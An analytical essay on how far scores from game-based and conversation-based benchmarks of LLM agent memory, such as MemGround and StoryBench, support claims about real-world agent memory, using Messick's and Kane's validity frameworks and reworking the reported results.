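# Narrow task coverage in benchmarks of LLM agent memory and what their results show about real-world use

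## What agent memory is and what it means for a memory test to be valid

An AI agent's long-term memory is its ability to keep information from earlier interactions and use it later. For example, a coding agent might work for a month on an electricity company's billing software. In week one, the developers tell the agent that they have decided to store every price as a whole number of cents. In week three, several hundred exchanges later, someone asks it to add a discount feature and doesn't mention cents. If the agent doesn't apply the earlier decision, it writes code that looks fine but produces wrong invoices.

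Researchers measure this capacity with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some of these benchmarks consist of a handful of games, and their designers draw conclusions from them about agent memory in general. Validity here concerns how much we can conclude about the billing agent in week three from a score on a few games. Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for discussing validity decades before researchers began testing language models' memory.

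### How an agent keeps and recalls information

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one call to the next. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it observes something, acts through a tool or a command, and observes again. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop and includes a step where the agent updates its internal state or memory after seeing an action's result. For the billing agent, one pass through the loop might be reading a failing test, editing a file and running the test again.

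At each step, the model can use only what is in its context window, the text it processes in a single call. Windows have grown a great deal, and *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) cites models that accept more than a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But the window still has a hard limit, and once the history exceeds it, some of the history has to be left out. A common remedy is to have the model summarise older exchanges and keep only the summary.

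*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives an example of how repeated summarizing can lose information. An agent that handles 50 interactions a day has a history of 350 turns after a week, and by then rolling summaries have condensed it at least three times. An instruction from day one, such as a warning never to call the production database directly, may survive the first condensation, but rare and important details like this tend to drop out by the third. The figures are illustrative, not measured, though the mechanism is plausible. A larger context window postpones the loss, but models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near its beginning or end.

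The other place to keep information is an external memory store, which is a set of files, a database or a searchable index outside the model. A memory system, such as Mem0 or A-MEM, is software that a developer adds to a model to write to the store, search it and maintain it. A store can hold years of records, but a record affects what the agent does only after the memory system copies it into the context window. To find out whether a memory system helps, researchers compare it with an in-context baseline, which is the same model without the memory system, using only what fits in its context window.

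Du writes the arrangement as two equations. Let xₜ stand for the input at step t, gₜ for the agent's current goals and Mₜ for the contents of its memory. The agent's action is then

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

where R is the operation that reads from memory and π is the policy, meaning the model's way of turning all of this into an action. Afterwards the memory changes:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

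Here oₜ is the environment's response, rₜ is a reward signal if there is one, and U covers everything the memory system does to its records. The equations show that the agent's actions depend on what it wrote earlier, and what it writes next depends on those actions, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps. R also searches using the current input, which is often a poor guide to what the agent needs. For example, the request "add a discount" does not closely resemble the note "store prices in cents", even though the agent needs that note to write the discount code correctly.

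In practice R and U consist of four operations, whose names vary in the literature. Writing means extracting from the week-one discussion the fact that prices are stored as whole cents. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe it as extracting what may prove useful rather than saving the whole history verbatim. If the developers notice in week two that the price of a kilowatt-hour varies by fractions of a cent from month to month, and switch to thousandths of a cent, updating means changing the stored record to match. Retrieving means finding that record in week three, starting from a request that does not mention it. Forgetting means discarding obsolete or useless records, so that the whole-cents rule is not retrieved alongside the new one. Updating and forgetting overlap, and Hu, Wang and McAuley call both overwriting and removal "selective forgetting".

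A failure in any of these operations makes the invoices come out wrong, so a score that counts only final answers will not show which operation failed.

### What a memory benchmark consists of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, one of the paper's examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In a memory benchmark, the phenomenon is long-term memory or some part of it, and these benchmarks differ mostly in the task.

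In conversation benchmarks, an agent receives a long history, usually a dialogue, and then answers questions about it. The history in LoCoMo runs to about 10,000 tokens, which fits entirely in a current model's context window. LongMemEval has 500 questions on histories of 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley built, splits novels, documents and dialogues into chunks and feeds them to the agent one at a time, as if they were turns in a conversation.

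Work benchmarks give the agent a task in a software repository, on a website or in a customer-service case and score whether it completes the task, so memory affects the score only to the extent that the task requires it. *MemGym* (2026), a memory benchmark that draws on coding, web and research tasks, lists SWE-Gym (repository coding) and τ²-bench (dialogue with a user while operating tools) among its predecessors.

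In game benchmarks, the agent explores a game, uncovers information gradually, and needs what it found earlier to progress. *MemGround* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is one such benchmark, built from three games.

Designers have good practical reasons to choose games. The program behind a game holds its complete state, so at every step the designer knows where each object is, who has said what, and which clue depends on which. Ding and colleagues say they chose games because the pieces of information and their dependencies are explicit, while the structure is still rich. Checking is also easy, at least for progress through the game, because a password either opens the file or does not. Games can also generate long histories without a person at the other end, whereas agent benchmarks built on real work can be expensive to run; *MemGym* rates the minimum cost of SWE-Gym as high. The month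 of billing work has none of these advantages. Nobody keeps a master list of which of the company's decisions were in force on which day, so there is nothing to check the agent's answers against.

### Construct validity and the two ways to lose it

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. That ability, called the "construct", can't be observed directly. Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. It therefore makes little sense to call a set of games valid or invalid without saying what conclusion their scores are meant to support. Scores on the same three games might support the conclusion that a system keeps track of objects in text adventures, but not the conclusion that it has a good memory.

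Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence for construct validity. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Messick names two major threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability. For example, a memory system that saves everything and never overwrites or deletes could do very well at a detective game in which new clues add to earlier ones but never change them. On the billing project, the same system would keep both the whole-cents rule and the thousandths rule and might return either. Its high game score would fairly measure writing and retrieving but not updating.

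Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the ability being tested raises or lowers scores. An agent may have every clue available and still fail to work out who the murderer is, so its weak deduction produces a poor memory score. Messick describes a similar problem in history and science tests, where difficult prose lowers the scores of pupils who know the subject but read poorly. Scores can also be too high. A model whose training data included a walkthrough of the game can answer without having retained anything from play, much as a pupil can do well on a comprehension passage he already knows. Output format is another source of this variance. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats that can themselves be hard for models.

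Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant if a test is meant to measure mathematical knowledge, but relevant if it is meant to measure a broader mathematical competence. Similarly, deduction in a detective game contaminates the score if the designers say that they measure memory. It belongs in the score if they say that they measure reasoning over remembered evidence, but then a low score no longer shows that the agent forgot anything.

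Designing a test to reduce one of these threats also tends to increase the other. A bare recall task measures little besides memory, but it leaves out much of what memory does in practice. A richer task covers more of this, but it also involves planning, reading and prior knowledge, any of which may determine the score. Messick was especially concerned about irrelevant variance in elaborate, supposedly authentic simulations, because people can respond to incidental cues in the setting. Adding realistic detail to a memory game therefore doesn't necessarily improve it.

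### From a game score to a decision

To help locate threats to validity in a particular argument, the measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the argument from test to use into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains the scheme for medical educators, who test trainees on simulators and have much the same worry about them as one might have about games. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies it to machine learning and expresses it as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I: measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, license an inference I. Inferences that reach further beyond the measurements need more assumptions. The paper also borrows Kane's image of a bridge with several spans to explain that one failed inference can undermine the conclusion even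 if the others are sound.

An invented score shows what goes into A at each step. Suppose an agent with memory system X plays 400 steps of a text game set in a country house. It then answers 50 four-option questions about who has which object and where, and gets 36 (72%) right.

**Scoring** treats the 36 correct answers as a measure of how well the agent retained what happened in the house. This assumes that the score reflects retention and little else, which isn't quite true here because an agent that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. If the agent either retained a fact or guessed blindly, the number retained, K, satisfies K + (50 − K)/4 = 36, so K is about 31, or 63% rather than 72%. Open-ended answers mostly remove the guessing problem but introduce a marking problem, since a person or a program must judge whether "the gardener's hut" is the same place as "the potting shed".

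**Generalisation** moves from performance on these 50 questions to expected performance across the whole range of tasks that the test represents. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, a 2015 article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, uses Kane's term for that range, the "universe of generalisation", and describes it as the tasks that the assessment might reasonably have included. This step adds the assumption that the sample represents the universe. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for the simplest case, where the universe is just more items from the same source. The test items must be independent of the models, they must be random draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. If 50 questions met those conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate in this house would run from about 60% to 84%. That interval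 understates the uncertainty, because questions about a single playthrough are not really independent of one another.

Few people, however, care about this one house. They want results that apply to other games, and for that purpose the sample size is one. Another thousand questions about the house would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how scores vary from game to game. Conversation and work benchmarks can be criticized on similar grounds, since *MemGym* lists only one agentic scenario for each of the nine other benchmarks in its comparison.

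Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. A claim that system X beats system Y may therefore hold on a new test even when a claim that X scores 72% does not. But this evidence comes from image classifiers, and separate evidence is needed to show whether memory systems also keep their ranking.

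**Extrapolation** takes the score on games as a sign of how the agent will do on the billing software. It adds the rather demanding assumption that whatever made the agent succeed or fail in the house also operates at work. A question about the brass key contains the words "brass key", which work well as a search query, but the request for a discount contains no phrase that works as well. A game's author includes most details for a purpose, whereas much of a project's history is chatter. Cook and Hatala list evidence that can support extrapolation, such as a correlation between test scores and performance in a real setting, or a demonstration that experts outscore novices. For memory systems, direct evidence would come from running the same systems on real projects and checking whether the two sets of scores agree. Resemblance between the game and the workplace can also count as evidence,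 though psychologists have long disputed whether a memory test needs it.

**Decision** turns the estimate into an action. Say that a rival system, Y, scored 66% in the house, and the electricity company buys X. The company is assuming that X's lead of three questions out of 50 matters for its purposes and outweighs differences in price, speed and handling of customer data. Even a sound measurement can fail at this step. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because antigen levels are frequently raised in men without cancer, the test leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. The test remains useful for following the disease in men who have already been treated.

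The whole chain needs more evidence when a wrong choice would do more harm. A hobbyist choosing a memory system for a recipe assistant can reasonably go by the game score and switch later. A hospital choosing one for a triage agent would need evidence for every link, because the agent must not lose track of a patient's allergy.

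## MemGround: three games and the claims drawn from them

Ding and colleagues published MemGround in April 2026. They argue that earlier benchmarks mostly have models look up facts in a fixed text, whereas an agent at work has to track things that change while it acts. They divide long-term memory into three tiers and test each with one game. Surface state memory is keeping track of what has happened and the current situation. Temporal associative memory is connecting events in the right order. Reasoning-based memory, the top tier, is drawing conclusions from evidence scattered over many fragments.

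### The three games

Ding and colleagues test surface state memory with logs of tabletop role-playing sessions. Players speak for their characters, a game master describes the world, and dice decide whether risky actions succeed. The logs come from three campaigns, *Terror on the Orient Express*, *Spring Snow Incident* and *Cold Wind Howling*. One question asks what followed from two failed dice rolls in a ritual scene. According to the reference answer, player 6 failed an occult check with a roll of 64 against 55, and black mist rose from the water. Player 4 then failed with 95 against 57. The ritual bowl shattered, the feather and wax were gone, and the party had to find replacements before trying again. All the evidence for this answer is in eleven consecutive lines of the log.

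The model reads a log of this game instead of playing it. Ding and colleagues tell it in the prompt that it is a reading-comprehension expert reviewing a log. When the log is too long for the available context, the model condenses what it has read to between 50% and 60% of its length, merging earlier summaries into each new one. Conversation benchmarks work in much the same way, so the complaint about fixed texts also applies to MemGround's first tier, which supplies 409 of the benchmark's 482 questions.

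MemGround tests temporal associative memory with *No Case Should Remain Unsolved* (*No Case*), a game the South Korean developer Somi released in January 2024. The player is a retired police detective trying to rebuild her memories of an old case about a missing girl, Siwon. The A.V. Club's reviewer spent a single night on it (*This quiet, sad detective game is an antidote for gaming excess*). In MemGround's version, the agent reads fragments of testimony and uses keywords from them to open further fragments. It also has to work out which witness each fragment belongs to and put each witness's fragments in chronological order. Each correct pair of neighbouring fragments earns a point, and enough points earn a key that opens a fragment behind a yellow lock. Pink and purple locks open when the agent answers a question correctly. A run lasts at most 600 steps.

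One question on *No Case* is how Siwon and a boy called Myeong-ho each coped after the death of Choi Donggeon's wife. Siwon grew attached to the nanny and called her Mom. Myeong-ho took an umbrella whenever he went out, because his mother had promised that if he forgot it, she would make the rain stop. An agent needs three separate fragments to answer, one about the nanny, one about the two children and one about the umbrella.

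*Type Help*, the game for reasoning-based memory, is a free browser game by William Rous. mssv's *The Gothic Mystery of Type Help* (2025) puts its length at five hours. The player has audio transcripts from the investigation of Galley House, where a number of people died and no culprit was clear. To open a transcript, the player must type its filename, which encodes a time, a room and the people present. File 04-BI-6-9, for example, covers the fourth time slot in the billiard room, with persons 6 and 9. A player can guess that it exists because, at the end of a scene in the third time slot, person 9 insists that Edmund Galley come to the billiard room for a private talk.

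One question from *Type Help* asks what the visitor guided to the house by Harry Thornton found near a body. To answer it, the agent has to combine four files. The first identifies the visitor as John Hobbes, and the second puts him in the study for the night. In the third, someone discovers a dead man in the study, and Hobbes finds an object beside the body. In the fourth, Hobbes hands the object to Martha Galley, who recognises it as the key to the chapel.

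An agent playing *Type Help* has up to 1,000 steps. If it opens no new file for 50 steps, the benchmark program gives it a hint about how to open one, and the run ends after 200 steps without a new file. Ding and colleagues report that agents often got stuck for long stretches and made progress only after a hint. The hint rule therefore affected how much an agent read, and so how much it had to remember.

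The models' training data may also have included the solution, since players have posted *Walkthrough / Gradual Hints for "Type Help"* on a public interactive-fiction forum. The low scores on this game suggest that any exposure didn't help much.

### How MemGround scores an agent

After reading or exploring, the model answers open-ended questions: 187, 131 and 91 on the three role-play campaigns, 27 on *No Case* and 46 on *Type Help*. Another language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, acts as the judge. The main score, QA Overall, is a weighted sum of six components:

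QA Overall = 0.30 × Acc + 0.30 × Read + 0.15 × Comp + 0.15 × Dep + 0.05 × Inst + 0.05 × Cit

Acc records whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. Read checks whether the model's reasoning uses the key passages, and Cit whether the answer reflects the key events. Comp measures how well the model combines information from several sections, and Dep gives more credit for answers that need longer chains of inference. Inst checks format, requiring explicit reasoning with connectives such as "because" or "therefore", a separate conclusion and a suitable length.

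Correctness thus carries less than a third of the weight, and a model can get five points for using the word "therefore". GPT-5.2 passed the format check on every *Type Help* question, so five of its 23.6 points on that game have nothing to do with memory. The check has little effect on comparisons between models, because most of them pass it most of the time, but a QA Overall of 24 doesn't mean that a model answered 24% of the questions correctly.

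Ding and colleagues use two further metrics to measure gameplay. Memory Fragments Unlocked (MFU) is the share of fragments the agent opened, and Memory Fragments with Correct Order (MFCO) scores how well it reconstructed their sequence. In *No Case*, most of the closed-source models without a memory system opened more than 80% of the fragments, but their MFCO scores were much lower. The 80% may be less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the fragments in the original game are available from the start, according to Musings from Lythos' *Media in Review*.

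Ding and colleagues diagram the routes that models took through *Type Help* and compare them with a human route. Over a stretch of eight files, the human route has seven links between files. Claude-Opus-4.6 made eleven links, six of which match the human's, and GPT-5.2 made three, two of which match. Yet the two models' QA Overall scores on the game are almost identical, at 23.8 and 23.6 respectively. Eight files is a small sample, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that exploring like a human and answering questions well are the same ability.

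### What the models scored

The table gives QA Overall for every configuration. The role-play figure averages the three campaigns, as Ding and colleagues do. "In context" means the model had no added memory system.

| Model | Memory | Role-play logs | *No Case* | *Type Help* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | in context | 26.3 | 41.6 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | in context | 31.4 | 37.6 | 28.0 |
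| Claude-Opus-4.6 | in context | 38.1 | 47.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | in context | 51.5 | 28.6 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Mem0 | 48.1 | 31.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | A-MEM | 53.8 | 41.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | in context | 25.8 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Mem0 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | A-MEM | 38.7 | 8.6 | 17.3 |

Whether a memory system helps depends on the game. Adding Mem0 to GPT-5.2 lowered its score by 3.4 points on the role-play logs but raised it by 3.3 on *No Case* and 5.0 on *Type Help*. A-MEM raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.3 points on the logs and 13.2 on *No Case* but lowered it by 1.8 on *Type Help*. With Qwen, A-MEM raised the score by 12.9 points on the logs but lowered it by 4.4 on *No Case*. Of the four pairings of model and memory system, only Qwen with Mem0 had a higher score on all three games than the model alone.

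Even within the role-play logs, adding a memory system can raise or lower a model's score. On *Terror on the Orient Express*, Mem0 and A-MEM improved GPT-5.2's score by 10.8 and 16.5 points. On the other two campaigns, including *Spring Snow Incident*, both systems lowered it. A developer who tested only one campaign would therefore reach a conclusion about whether GPT-5.2 needs a memory system that depended on which campaign they chose.

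Some of these differences involve very few answers. Under Acc, GPT-5.2 got 5 of the 27 *No Case* questions right in context and 11 with A-MEM, a fairly large change. On *Type Help* it got 11 of 46 right in context and 10 with Mem0. Its five-point gain with Mem0 on that game therefore came from the other components of the score, mainly because the judge found that answers with Mem0 reflected the evidence better.

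### From the scores to a claim about memory

Some of Ding and colleagues' claims are much broader than others, and each depends on a different part of Kane's chain of inferences. The narrowest claim is that these models got these scores on these games. Reading the scores as measurements of memory requires only the scoring inference, but even that is doubtful for the two games the agent actually plays.

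An agent that gives up exploring early will get a low QA score on these games however good its memory is. Ding and colleagues analyse two failures of this kind. Asked how the two children coped with the loss of their mother, GPT-5.2 gave a plausible answer about belief in heaven and moral conflict, but it had never opened the fragments about the nanny and the umbrella. Asked what Hobbes found near the body, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview answered "the invitation", but it had never reached the file in which Martha Galley identifies the key. Neither model had read the evidence it needed, so neither failure was a case of forgetting. Remembering earlier clues surely helps an agent find later ones, but guessing filenames also takes deduction and persistence. MemGround's question files list the fragments that each answer requires, so it would be easy to score separately the questions whose evidence the agent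 had opened.

Ordering fragments is also partly a test of deduction. Gemini scored its first points in *No Case* by putting four pieces of testimony in the right order. The fragments had no explicit times, and Gemini's stated reason for the order was that the speaker's attitude shifts from dismissive to worried. It also seems to have used a doorbell mentioned in two of the fragments. These are sound inferences, but an agent could make them with all four fragments in view, without having to remember them.

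Inconsistent names in the text are another source of variance irrelevant to memory. In the samples that Ding and colleagues print, the missing girl is Siwon in some places and Xiyuan in others, and the nanny is Shin Hyejin, Shin Huijing or Shin Hui-jing. These look like different romanisations of the same names. An agent that searches its memory for "Siwon" may miss a record about "Xiyuan".

MemGround also makes a somewhat broader claim, that closed-source models consistently outperform the open-source one. This generalises across models as well as questions and games, but Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct is the only model in the open-source group. The paper classes DeepSeek-V3.2 as closed-source, although its developers subtitled their own report *Pushing the frontier of open large language models*. Qwen does have the lowest in-context average on every game, but "consistently" is too strong, since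 Qwen beat Gemini on two of the three role-play campaigns, by 24.6 to 23.7 and by 32.2 to 24.4.

Ding and colleagues also claim that performance "sharply deteriorates" as the games become more demanding. If this means that scores fall at each step from the role-play logs to *No Case* to *Type Help*, it is true of only one of the five in-context models, GPT-5.2. Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude scored between 6 and 15 points higher on *No Case* than on the logs. Qwen fell steeply on *No Case* and then recovered by a point on *Type Help*. The five models average 34.6 on the logs, 33.7 on *No Case* and 23.6 on *Type Help*, so the first two tiers are about equally hard and only *Type Help* is clearly harder. The claim has better support if it refers only to the drop from the logs to *Type Help*, the comparison Ding and colleagues make explicitly. Four of the five models scored lower on *Type Help*,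 while Gemini scored slightly higher.

MemGround's explanation is that current models "excel at passive information extraction but struggle with active, nonlinear synthesis". Most people would not describe in-context scores between 26 and 52 on the role-play logs as excelling. More importantly, the explanation moves from games to mental abilities, a step that Kane's four inferences don't list separately. Kane offered the four "as examples and not as a checklist", as quoted in *The interpretation-use argument*, a paper on assessment in the education of health professionals, and assessors should add whatever inferences their own claims need. MemGround needs an inference from each game to its tier. That inference assumes that the role-play questions require surface state memory, and that *Type Help* is hard because of the kind of memory it demands.

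The first half of that assumption fails for at least some questions. One question is how a character called Long'er differs from his companions in his attitude to another character, Rumia, and what this suggests about his level of awareness. To answer it, a model has to interpret a personality from a few lines of dialogue, which has little to do with tracking current state. As for the second half, *Type Help* differs from the logs in its text, its length, its hints and the need to guess filenames, and with one game per tier nobody can tell which of these differences lowered the scores. Cook and Hatala advise assessors to write out their assumptions in advance and collect evidence on the most questionable ones first. The match between MemGround's games and tiers would be a good one to start with.

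The broadest claims are in the abstract and the conclusion. In the abstract, Ding and colleagues write that state-of-the-art models and memory agents still struggle with dynamic tracking, temporal association and complex reasoning "in interactive environments". This generalises from three games to interactive environments at large, and the logs are not interactive. In the conclusion, they write that current systems "still struggle to consistently maintain coherent long-term memory", without mentioning any environment. All the scores come from gameplay, so a reader who applies this conclusion to a coding agent or a customer-service agent is extrapolating.

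"Struggle" also implies a standard of comparison, but the tables of question results contain no human score. A reader can't tell whether a person who had played *Type Help* for five hours would get 30% of the questions right or 90%. It would be surprising if people did as badly as the models, but the detective game is presumably hard for them too, since it hides a key in the fourth relevant file.

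Ding and colleagues recommend neither Mem0 nor A-MEM, but a developer who uses their table to choose between the two is making a decision inference. For an agent running on GPT-5.2, the role-play logs and *No Case* favour A-MEM, while *Type Help* favours Mem0.

The MemGround paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the benchmark consists of "only three representative game scenarios", which cannot fully represent the diversity of real-world demands on long-term memory. It also notes that the benchmark is mostly text-based, while many real agents also handle images, spatial navigation or physical surroundings. This admission is fair, but the wording of the abstract and conclusion does not reflect it. Calling the scenarios "representative" also assumes part of what is in doubt, because three scenarios can represent a wider range only if someone has defined that range and shown that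 these three are typical of it.

### StoryBench, a benchmark with one game

*StoryBench* (Wan and Ma, 2025), a benchmark from June 2025, is narrower than MemGround. Its entire test comes from one work of interactive fiction, *The Invisible Guardian*. Wan and Ma transcribed the game from its prologue to its fifth chapter, producing 311 scenes and 86 decision points. They preferred a game to real-world data because real data are messy and rarely have clear paths to success or failure. They also hoped that transcribing the game themselves would keep the test out of models' training data, though a model may still have read about the plot of a published game.

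The model reads a scene, chooses among a few options and reads what happens next. In the Immediate Feedback setting, it learns at once if a choice was wrong and tries again. In Self Recovery, the story continues after a wrong choice until it reaches a failure ending. The model must then find its earliest mistake and resume from there, so it needs to remember its earlier decisions. If it fails at the same point nine times in a row, the program reveals the right answer.

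Wan and Ma tested four models ten times in each setting. With Immediate Feedback, the results were:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on hard decisions | Runs completed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5-pro | 81.0% | 74.5% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.9% | 69.4% | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 66.9% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5% | 60.2% | 5 |

Doubao was the most accurate model, but Claude completed the most runs, so which one has the best memory depends on the measure. Wan and Ma argue that completion should count for more, because accuracy along the way means little if the model never finishes. In their introduction, they call GPT-4o and Claude the relatively stronger models, although GPT-4o had the lowest first-attempt accuracy of the four.

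Self Recovery was much harder. The four models completed 7 of 40 runs in total, compared with 19 of 40 with Immediate Feedback. Wan and Ma ran it in two batches of five trials per model. For the second batch, they filtered out sensitive vocabulary, such as words for weapons, and limited each turn to 5,000 tokens. Claude completed two runs in the first batch and none in the second, while GPT-4o went from none to two. Five trials are too few to show that the changes caused this reversal. But GPT-4o had already run into content filters with Immediate Feedback, and a run that stops because of a filter doesn't test the model's memory.

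Wan and Ma were surprised to find that some models chose correctly on the first attempt more often in Self Recovery than with Immediate Feedback. Doubao rose from 79% to 83% and DeepSeek-R1 from 65% to 75%. They suggest that constant correction disrupts a model's grasp of the longer story. A simpler explanation is that the averages seem to cover only completed runs. With Immediate Feedback, Doubao completed three runs and averaged 14.67 retries, which is 44 divided by 3. Claude completed eight and averaged 20.88, which is 167 divided by 8. The Self Recovery figures of 83% and 75% each come from a batch in which the model completed only one run. A run completed in the harder setting is likely to be one in which the model happened to choose well from the beginning.

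Some of the decisions have little to do with memory. In the opening scene, an old teacher accuses the hero, Xiao Tu, of betraying the leaders of the student union, and the first choice is whether to protest his innocence or keep silent. After one scene there is hardly anything to remember, so the model has to guess what the game's writers had in mind. Wan and Ma separate easy decisions from hard ones, but they count a decision as hard if it requires distant recall, tracking hidden changes or reasoning in several steps. A low score on hard decisions could therefore reflect weak memory or weak reasoning.

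StoryBench also provides no evidence about memory systems. Wan and Ma left out Mem0 and similar software because, they said, these mainly retrieve isolated facts, whereas the game requires reasoning over a sequence of events. That assumption was worth testing, particularly since MemGround later found that memory systems sometimes improve performance in games and sometimes worsen it.

In their limitations section, which resembles MemGround's, they note that all the scenarios come from a single domain, interactive fiction, and that this may limit how far the results generalise. They write in the abstract that their experiments demonstrate the benchmark's ability to "robustly and reliably assess LTM [long-term memory] in LLMs". The repeated trials support a claim about reliability within this one story, at least for the setting with feedback, but they can't show that the models would rank in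 the same order on another story.

### Newer models and newer games

All of these scores describe older models. The models in StoryBench were current in 2024 and early 2025, and those in MemGround in early 2026 at the latest, so "state-of-the-art" in MemGround's abstract refers to models that their developers have since replaced. It is unknown how much a newer model would improve on 24 points in *Type Help*, but results on other games suggest that such scores go out of date fast. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (2026) describes a ten-room adventure that its developer built in April as a private test. The player has to collect three keys and use a crank to work a rotating room. In August, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 became the first to solve the game. This is one small game, and a better score could come from better planning as easily as from better memory.

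The research group Epoch AI has run newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, on EBR-bench, a card-based game benchmark. Its experiments on whether models learn from one playthrough to the next would bear more directly on long-term memory than a single run through a detective story does. Since September 2026, however, Epoch AI has analysed those experiments internally instead of publishing them as interactive charts.

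Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, also built their test around a single game, one that human players win only 16% of the time at the lowest difficulty. Their aim was narrower than that of Ding and colleagues or Wan and Ma. They argue that when an agent adds everything it has seen to each prompt, nobody can isolate what any one part of its memory contributes. They therefore built an agent whose memory has separate layers that they can switch on and off. Without stored memory, the agent won 3 of 10 games. With a layer of strategic skills that the program supplies when they fit the situation, it won 6 of 10. If the layer made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still appear in about a quarter of such experiments. Cheng and colleagues call it the largest difference they observed, wording that suits a sample of ten games per condition. They have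 also released records of 298 games for others to analyse.

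## Which demands on memory a set of tasks covers

MemGround has 482 questions on three games, but neither number shows how much of long-term memory it covers. The number of items affects how precise a score is. The variety of settings affects whether the score would be similar in another story or office. The range of demands that the tasks place on memory determines which failures the benchmark can detect. People often fail to distinguish these three when they call a benchmark large, and the number of items is by far the easiest to increase.

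### A thousand items, one demand

Suppose a program writes a 1,000-line warehouse log in which each line records the shelf where a worker put a different parcel. The test has one question about each parcel. Memory system A saves every line and answers with the first one that mentions the parcel. System B replaces its record whenever a parcel moves. No parcel moves in this log, so both systems score 1,000 out of 1,000.

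If workers in a real warehouse later moved 300 of the parcels, A would send people to the wrong shelf 300 times and B never would. Moving a few dozen parcels in the test would separate the two systems, but adding another 10,000 questions of the same kind or changing the setting from parcels to library books or hospital beds would not.

Widely used benchmarks are fairly close to this example. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions on ten long dialogues. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from no more than two earlier sessions. They also found that the average number of updates or deletions before a question was zero for LoCoMo and two for LongMemEval.

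Developers of memory systems rely heavily on two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 systems from 2023 to 2026 and listed every benchmark on which each system's developers had tested it. LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62% of the list, and 30 of the systems had results on only one benchmark.

### Eight demands and how existing benchmarks rate

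Huang and colleagues, whose experiments compare eleven ways of storing an agent's memory, also set out eight demands that a long-running agent can face. The billing project supplies an example of each:

- Incremental writing: the agent writes to memory while it works and reads from it in between, for instance recording a pricing decision on Monday and consulting it on Tuesday.
- Update: a newer value replaces a stored fact, and the agent must use the newer one, as when thousandths of a cent replace whole cents.
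- Conflict: memory contains contradictory statements that the agent must resolve, such as two developers' different accounts of the tax rate.
- Consolidation: the answer depends on material spread over a long history, such as a summary of every tariff change that month.
- Temporal order: the agent must reason about dates or sequence, for example whether an invoice went out before the switch to thousandths.
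- Cross-session use: the current task depends on something from an earlier session.
- Past failures: memory holds failed attempts that the agent should learn from, such as a script that corrupted the test database.
- Forgetting: the benchmark rewards the agent for removing or suppressing something, such as the bank details of a customer who has left.

The table shows how Huang and colleagues rate the demands each benchmark covers. They give a full mark for a demand the benchmark was meant to test and a half mark for one that is incidental or only partly tested. Long-range understanding, test-time learning and conflict resolution are three parts of MemoryAgentBench. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text simulation, and BigCodeBench-Hard consists of programming problems.

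| Demand | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Long-range understanding | Test-time learning | Conflict resolution | ALFWorld | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental writing | half | half | half | half | half | half | none |
| Update | none | full | none | none | full | none | half |
| Conflict | none | half | none | none | full | none | none |
| Consolidation | half | half | full | half | none | half | half |
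| Temporal order | full | full | none | none | half | none | none |
| Cross-session use | full | full | half | half | half | full | half |
| Past failures | none | none | none | none | none | full | full |
| Forgetting | none | half | none | none | half | none | none |

The rows for incremental writing and forgetting contain no full mark. Incremental writing has none because in all five conversation-style tests the system stores the entire history before the first question arrives, and in ALFWorld the agent starts with a bank of 100 successes and 100 failures from other runs. Forgetting has none because LongMemEval and the conflict questions only require a system to keep outdated facts out of its answers, which it can do without deleting anything.

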